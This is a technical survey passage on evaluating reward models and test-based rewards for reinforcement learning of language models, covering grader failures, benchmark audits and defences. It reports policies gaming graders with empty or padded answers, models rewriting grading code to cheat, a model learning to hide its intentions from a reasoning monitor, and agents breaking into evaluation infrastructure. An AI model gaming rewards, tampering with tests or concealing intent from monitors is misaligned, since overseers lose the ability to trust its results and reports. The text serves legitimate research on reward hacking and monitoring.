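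*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the outcome of later training better than its average does.

Part of the explanation is that errors that count equally towards a grader's accuracy can affect training differently. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards an answer equals its probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and a useless one otherwise, with rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre answer's advantage is 0.34. The push towards it is 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, which is about 12 times the push towards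 the excellent answer. A grader that wrongly gave the mediocre answer zero would be less accurate, but it would improve training by removing that push, so that the policy moved towards the excellent answer instead.

Shang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, half credit for following one of them could lead the model to learn only the easy one. They also adjusted the accuracy measure to exclude errors that are harmless according to their theory. The new measure usually predicted training gains better, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

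### Controlled edits

A developer can also edit a solution and see whether the score responds as it should. Rewording a correct step shouldn't change the score, while adding an error should lower it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made thousands of such edits and tested two open step graders with 7 billion parameters each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change:

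| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style did not affect the scores from either the Skywork or the Qwen grader, an improvement on older reward models that gave long answers higher scores. Both graders penalised errors inconsistently, and a solution to the wrong question often kept a high score. The paper describes the Skywork grader as detecting swapped questions and the Qwen grader as missing them, but the averages don't entirely match this description, so the details are less certain. Some added assumptions may also have been harmless, since the rest of the solution stayed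 the same.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions and found that the smallest grader was far easier to fool than the two larger ones.

### A trial run against ground truth

The most direct test is to train a policy briefly on the grader's scores while tracking the policy's real accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues did this with GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using AIME 2024 problems and the step grader's scores as the only reward.

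With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response earned full reward because the grader checks for wrong steps and the sentence contains none.

During training with a smaller Skywork grader, which estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out what the grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy solve problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% doesn't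 mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy had hardly changed.

This was a hard test for any grader. A small model solves almost no AIME problems, so the policy had little chance of earning reward with correct answers, and exploiting the grader was the easiest way to raise its reward. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3 to 4% is about one problem. The runs show that these graders can't be the only reward for such a policy. The result might be different on problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

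### Two graders that looked alike until training

Gadetsky and colleagues used easier problems and stronger policies. They compared their unsupervised grader with one that had the same architecture and was trained on the same solutions, but with human step labels. To train the unsupervised grader, they showed a language model batches of about 13 solutions, with each step marked right or wrong up to a proposed first mistake. They used the probability the model gave those marks to measure how plausible the proposed mistakes were, and trained the grader to propose plausible ones.

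The two graders were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, averaging 60.1% and 60.0% on three mathematics benchmarks. As rewards, they behaved very differently. The table gives the average score on the same three benchmarks after training:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 43.2 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Grader with human labels | 45.8* | Collapsed | Collapsed |
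| Same, plus verifier on 10% of problems | 46.5* | Collapsed | 47.2* |
| Unsupervised grader | 47.3 | 54.3 | 48.6* |
| Same, plus verifier on 10% of problems | 47.2 | 54.1 | 48.2* |

An asterisk marks a score from the last model saved before at least one run collapsed. "Collapsed" means a run failed too early to leave a usable model.

Trained with the human-label grader, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. The policies ended up writing nothing or just two line breaks, which the grader scored at about 0.65. The unsupervised grader lasted through all 532 updates with both mathematics models, but with Qwen2.5-7B it failed, more mildly, after about 100. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, the policy correctly split the equation into two cases and stopped. The grader scored such openings between 0.94 and 0.99.

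To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third grader by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised grader. The empty answers disappeared, but the policy learned to put its whole solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method, though it is unclear what about them helped. With only three runs per setting, the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Still, the benchmark-style test of choosing among eight answers did not predict that one grader would fail so much sooner.

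### Which defences hold up

These results are evidence against verifying only a small share of the answers. Gadetsky and colleagues checked final answers on 10% of the problems and added the result to the step reward. This didn't reliably delay the collapse, and with the smallest policy and the human-label grader the collapse came earlier. The likely reason is that an empty answer still received its full 0.65 reward on the other 90% of problems. HERO's bands, which keep a wrong answer from outranking a right one, protect much better, but they need a checkable answer for every problem.

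Using the lowest step score instead of the sum prevents padding, but a policy can still score well by saying almost nothing, because a single safe sentence contains no low-scoring step. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum with the Qwen grader, and Gadetsky and colleagues used a close approximation of it in all their runs. According to Gadetsky and colleagues, the developers of that approximation also consider hacking inevitable when step scores are the only reward. Giving step rewards only to attempts that reach a final answer would rule out empty answers and abandoned openings, but not elaborate wrong solutions.

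Reducing the weight of step rewards over time made training work for the video-editing agent described earlier, but the right schedule depends on the run. A schedule that keeps full weight for the first 100 updates would not have helped the policy that collapsed before update 50. It would be safer to lower the weight when measured accuracy stops rising with the reward.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers can help it correct errors the policy has learned to exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Over-optimization shrank from round to round. Keeping all the earlier preference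 data worked far better than the alternatives, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, but restarting also discards the policy's earlier progress.

PRIME can update its grader throughout a single run because a verifier supplies new labels. Without a verifier, someone has to keep judging the policy's latest answers.

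Stopping early is the simplest defence, and the asterisked scores in the table are some evidence that it works. The smallest policy, saved before it collapsed under the human-label grader, still beat the one trained with the verifier alone. The collapses were easy to spot without an answer key, because answers suddenly became short while the reward jumped. The Skywork run had no such collapse, so only a check against true answers would have revealed the problem.

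A KL penalty does not replace that check. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A developer also cannot take a safe divergence from Aouad and colleagues' formula and apply it to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement.

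### Rewarding reasoning that people also want to monitor

Step rewards also affect how well people can oversee a model. Lightman and colleagues (2023) argued that rewarding steps is good for safety because it trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse. Gadetsky and colleagues (2026) repeat the concern that outcome rewards can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A reward on the text can make reasoning easier to read, as DeepSeek's language reward did for R1 in 2025.

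The opposing argument is that written reasoning is useful evidence only if the model has no incentive to make it look good. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat the tests. A monitor model caught the cheating more often when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, which made the monitor another learned reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more, the model over-optimized the monitor's verdict and kept cheating without revealing its intention in its reasoning.

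The 2026 results on step graders also suggest that these graders can reward invalid reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run produced text that looked like careful mathematics but wasn't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists fabricated reasoning, padding and flattery among the ways policies exploit graders. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, step rewards raised accuracy but led to fewer logically valid solutions in a small sample.

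Part of this dispute is about what the written reasoning is for. In a mathematics solution, the steps are the work itself, and rewards from an accurate grader encourage correct steps. When people read a model's reasoning to learn what it intends, a reward for acceptable-looking text encourages the model to leave out whatever the grader would penalize, and readers cannot independently check a stated intention as they can an algebra step.

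Developers can reward the steps of a finished solution, or an agent's actions, and leave the private reasoning before them unscored. They can also keep a monitor's verdicts out of the reward and use them only to investigate problems. Rewarding the steps or actions may still affect the private reasoning, because the same model writes both and habits learned in one could spread to the other. A developer could test for this by giving the model tasks with a known way to cheat, before and after training with step rewards, and counting how often a monitor that reads its reasoning catches it cheating.

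## Where environment feedback exists and how far it can be trusted

The most reliable defences against a failing grader tie it to a check that the policy can't influence, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Developers have such checks for some kinds of work and almost none for others. Programming has plenty, but recent audits have found that many of them grade solutions incorrectly.

### Four conditions

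A signal from the environment is useful for training if it meets four conditions:

1. It is automatic, so nobody has to judge each attempt.
2. It is cheap and fast enough to run many thousands of times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run needed about 5.3 million checks.
3. It shows partial progress, so failed attempts can get different scores.
4. It is hard to cheat, meaning that a policy can't easily satisfy it without doing the task.

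*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses a similar list for coding rewards: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability roughly covers the first two conditions, and faithfulness and robustness cover the fourth. The list omits partial progress, which a policy that already succeeds fairly often can do without.

The table applies the conditions to ten kinds of work. It is a rough guide, since individual tasks vary.

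| Work | What the check examines | When the signal arrives | Hardest condition to meet | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether each step follows from the rules | After each step | Partial progress | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Competition code | Output on fixed inputs | Seconds after the program is finished | Partial progress | Inputs that no test covers |
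| Repository bug fixes | Tests from the original fix, and older tests that must still pass | Minutes after the patch | Hard to cheat | Untested behaviour, security, maintainability |
| GPU kernels | Output and running time | After compiling and timing | Hard to cheat | Other input sizes and other hardware |
| Database queries | Rows returned from a test database | Seconds after the query | Partial progress | Whether the query works on other data |
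| Web and office tasks | Final state of a site or file | Usually at the end | Automatic | Side effects, and the quality of the work |
| Laboratory science | A measurement | Hours to months later | Cheap | Whether the result holds up, and why it occurred |
| Long documents | Length, format, whether quotations match their sources | After the draft | Hard to cheat | Whether the argument is sound |
| Legal or strategic advice | Whether cited laws and cases exist; sometimes the eventual outcome | At once for citations, years later for outcomes | Automatic | What other advice would have led to |
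| Conversation | Ratings, or whether the user comes back | Seconds to weeks later | Hard to cheat | Whether the answer was true or helped |

Formal proof comes closest to meeting all four. Its main weakness is that errors can enter when ordinary mathematics is translated into formal statements. For example, someone might mistakenly write a theorem about "a whole number between 2 and 3". Because no such number exists, a policy can prove anything about it, and Lean will accept the proof.

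In competition code, the problem statement fixes the right output for every valid input, but the tests can be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests for 122 problems in CodeContests, a widely used collection, on solutions listed there as correct, and for 35 of the problems at least one solution failed. Many of the tests were made by automatically changing older ones, which sometimes produced inputs that the problem rules out, such as a zero where the number must be positive. *CodeContests+* (2025) therefore treats a set of tests as a classifier and measures how often it passes correct programs and how often it fails incorrect ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* later raised the number of tests per problem from about 100 to about 200, because many of the existing ones were too alike to catch different mistakes.

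When the reward depends on speed, it is hard to decide how to combine several measurements. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents speed up software libraries, a task similar to writing GPU kernels. The reward is 1 if the output is correct and the average speed-up beats that of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The average is a geometric mean, and any function that got slower counts as unchanged. If three functions run 4 times, 2 times and 0.5 times as fast as before, the score is the cube root of 4 × 2 × 1, or 2, so the agent isn't penalized for halving the speed of the third function. Because the threshold is fixed, the agent also gets no reward for partial progress towards it.

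An incorrect database query can still return the right rows. If every order in the test database dates from 2025, a query meant to find 2025 orders passes even if it doesn't filter by year. This resembles the silent errors that Qiu and colleagues found in data analysis, where code ran without an error message but gave a wrong result.

For web tasks, a stored copy of a site takes few resources to run and always behaves the same way, but it goes out of date as the real site changes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes OpenWebRL, which checks results on the live web for this reason. In laboratory work, a simulation or a learned model has to replace most of the measurements, because nobody can run millions of experiments for one training run.

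### What a passing test leaves open

Compiling shows only that a program follows the rules of its language, as CompCoder's blank programs demonstrated. Zhang therefore intends rewards from compiler diagnostics to supplement a reward for completing the task. Tests measure task completion more directly, but they check only part of a program's behaviour.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and audits of how well tests identify correct repairs. One study took 877 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, ran all the tests the projects' developers had written instead of only the selected ones, and found that 68 patches were wrong. It then found 260 patches that behaved differently from the original fix on automatically generated inputs. When people examined 77 of these, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and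 could not decide about the other 51. More careful checking doesn't always establish whether a patch is correct, because a bug report may not specify what should happen in the disputed case.

The software that runs the tests can also fail. In another audit in the review, correcting how a program read the test logs changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches, although the tests stayed the same.

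Tests often miss security flaws because they use ordinary input. A login page can pass every test with normal names and passwords and still let an attacker read the whole database. Some checks for dangerous faults don't require knowing the correct output. Opad, an older tool in the review, looks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that had passed their tests but were labelled incorrect. It also rejected a valid patch because fixing one bug had exposed an existing one.

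Maintainability is harder to test, since it concerns changes that nobody has asked for yet. *Multi-step SWE* tests it indirectly. An agent keeps building on its own code, and most later checks retest earlier behaviour. Badly organized code should make the later steps harder, so the agent that wrote it eventually has to deal with some of the problems it causes.

### An audit of the tests used in training

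*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks made for training. Each task pairs a bug report with the tests that came with the original fix. Collections like this normally admit a task if the broken code fails the tests and the original fix passes them. This check doesn't show that other correct fixes would pass or that wrong ones would fail.

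Two language models from different companies compared every requirement in the tests with the bug report. If either flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote a different fix that followed the report and ran the tests on it. The requirement counted as faulty only if a fix that the models rated reasonable failed the tests. To find patches that the tests had wrongly accepted, the models looked for ones that had broken something that used to work, and ran code to prove it.

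Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests, 26% were wrong, and the models could not agree that another 37% were right. The 55% figure depends on what counts as a reasonable fix. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55%, though it is probably still substantial.

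Other audits have found similar problems, though they count different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, had a model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 training tasks from three collections. On 30% of the tasks, such a patch earned full reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit in which 25 to 28.5% of tasks accepted a wrong patch.

Benchmarks that people have screened can still contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks were chosen because models failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of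 that benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers in the July audit named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found weak tests to be the most common fault. OpenAI's July audit may have found fewer weak tests because it drew partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too easy rarely causes a failure.

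### Unsolved tasks and wrong tests

The SWE-Gym audit suggests that an all-fail group may be the result of a faulty test. Tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in all eight attempts, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Larger groups, easier practice and denser rewards don't help much if the test requires a function name that isn't in the bug report.

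Dropping the unsolved tasks doesn't fix the problem either. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with any difference in reward, so they mostly wasted computation. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solved did more harm, because they supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the model, and a filter on success rates keeps them.

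In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to add a warning whenever a program used an outdated feature. The bug report didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the original fix. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two happened to match the sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording. With two successes in eight, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so it penalized four correct fixes.

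To measure the effect, they trained the model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

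The audited set had the same size and difficulty as the original. Its lead of two to three points is about as large as the variation between runs. But when gains are averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original tasks.

The extra tests in the last row made no clear difference, but Liu and colleagues found that stronger tests made a large one. They trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with stronger tests. After 200 updates, the second copy solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified, more than the first did at any measurement up to 350 updates. The two results are compatible because all 4,889 tasks had tests known to be too weak, while Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 143 of 512 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. However, Liu and colleagues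 ran each version only once.

In both experiments, stronger tests lowered the reward during training, so a developer who compared the runs by reward would have kept the weaker tests.

### When the policy attacks the test

So far the wrong patches have been honest mistakes. A policy can also learn to earn the reward by interfering with the check. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this by deliberately letting two small models change the code that graded their programs, without suggesting that they do so. Training went through the same three phases in all five repeated runs of each model:

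1. For about the first 10 steps, the models often tried to change the grading code, but mostly failed to gain by it.
2. Until about step 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems, and seldom succeeded because the problems were hard.
3. After that, they returned to changing the grading code, did it successfully, and soon did little else.

By the end of training, one model cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it could. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never been able to cheat.

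The models seem to have returned to cheating because rewards were scarce. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, though the other did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, cheating took over sooner. This links reward hacking to sparse rewards. If seven attempts in a group of eight fail and the eighth cheats, the cheat gets the same +2.65 that a lone honest success would have.

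In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of cheating, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else, without modeling the network itself. At each step, it samples attempts and adjusts the probabilities using rules fitted to a few real training runs. A cheat that is rewarded on one problem can raise the probability of cheating on others.

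After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the onset of cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans, with a typical error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each plan to predict the next five gave an error of 23.5%, because runs vary so much. How often a model cheated before training was a poor predictor of the onset.

Deng and colleagues found that two standard remedies for sparse rewards, sampling more attempts per problem and starting with easy problems, brought the onset of cheating forward, which is a problem for the outcome-only approach. Larger groups are more likely to include a cheat. If one attempt in 1,000 is a cheat, a group of 16 contains at least one 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones together at the end,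 where few honest successes compete with the cheats. Four problem orders that they designed and screened with the simulator delayed the onset by 97% on average.

The simulator needs earlier runs with the same problems and a way to detect the cheating, so it can't flag a loophole that nobody has noticed. Deng and colleagues doubt that developers can close every loophole in advance. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation.

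Closing known loopholes still helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that an agent in an ordinary setup obtained the answer by illegitimate means in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro, which raised its apparent success rate from 50% to 65%. They found no such cases when the agent was properly isolated.

Wu and Tang also tried to discourage cheating by lowering the reward of rollouts in which the model's internal activity resembled its activity when reading about shortcuts. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. A penalty from a language-model judge worked almost as well. But both methods make a detector part of the reward, which in OpenAI's experiments taught a model to hide its intentions. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying access to the tests is easier.

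A model that learns to cheat in training may also misbehave elsewhere, so a loophole in a coding test could do much more harm than wasting some training. Wu and Tang cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) as evidence that a model that starts by gaming a score can go on to broader misbehaviour, including deception. Deng and colleagues cite a later Anthropic study for the similar concern that hacking in training may lead to harmful actions once a model is in use.

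### Extending the checks

Most repositories have no tests for a new bug, and many are hard to run. Developers have tried four ways to get a reward in these cases, and each uses a learned model for part of the evaluation.

One option is to have a model write the tests. A computer still runs them, but the model decides what output is correct and may misread the bug report in the same way as the policy. Wu and colleagues tested this with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Of the patches that passed generated tests, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden official tests. When the models revised their patches using the generated tests, each got 22 more patches past those tests, but only 8 more of Claude's and 9 more of GPT-4o's also passed the official ones. Training on generated tests would apply the same pressure to pass them for much longer.

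*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies a stricter standard to generated tests, using 619 tasks. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the original fix, and they must also distinguish correct from incorrect patches in a pool of other attempts. Wu and colleagues report that the best system met the first requirement on 59% of tasks and the full standard on 9%. The official tests determine which patches count as correct, so some of the apparent errors may be due to flaws in the official tests.

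A model writes more demanding tests when it is shown the original fix, but those tests can also depend on details of that fix. One team strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, found this fault in 53 tasks, and had to revise or remove the new tests for those tasks.

Simulated environments replace the computer with a model. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent can train without running the repository's code, and a learned model predicts the reward the tests would have given. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a system called SIMIA, in which a strong language model generates the tools' outputs and the reward. This lets agents train where no real environment exists. But if the simulator wrongly reports that a command worked, the policy learns to rely on a command that will fail on a real machine.

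Execution-free verifiers keep the real code but don't run it. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a model to judge a patch in three steps. It writes a few questions about what a correct fix must do, sends agents to search the repository for answers, and then gives a score between 0 and 1. Shown one correct and one incorrect patch for SWE-bench Verified, it scored the correct one higher about 81% of the time. They then used it as the reward for a 9-billion-parameter model:

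| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Dockerless as the reward | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests as the reward | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The learned reward did nearly as well as the tests, but neither added much, so the tests were an easy standard to meet. Dockerless also needs the original fix for every bug. It was trained on examples where its verdict matched the tests, some of them from SWE-Gym tasks, so it may have learned to reject the same correct fixes that those tests reject.

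Such a verifier can be good at picking the best of several attempts and still fail as a reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse, much as Gadetsky and colleagues later found with step graders. The failing verifier was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones overall, and the gap between its confidence and its real accuracy was about three times as large. Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, while GRPO uses every score in the group. The final SWE-RM, trained on many more examples, worked better as a reward than tests did, by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. Shum and colleagues attribute this partly to its finer scores, which can separate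 two failed attempts.

Rubrics cover the widest range of tasks, because a judge can apply them to work that no program can run or test, including most of the tasks in the last three rows of the table. The Qwen Team uses them for the visible parts of websites, since a page can work correctly but look bad. For long tasks it uses an agent as the verifier, and for some real-world tasks it uses the users. It concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep improving the verifier.
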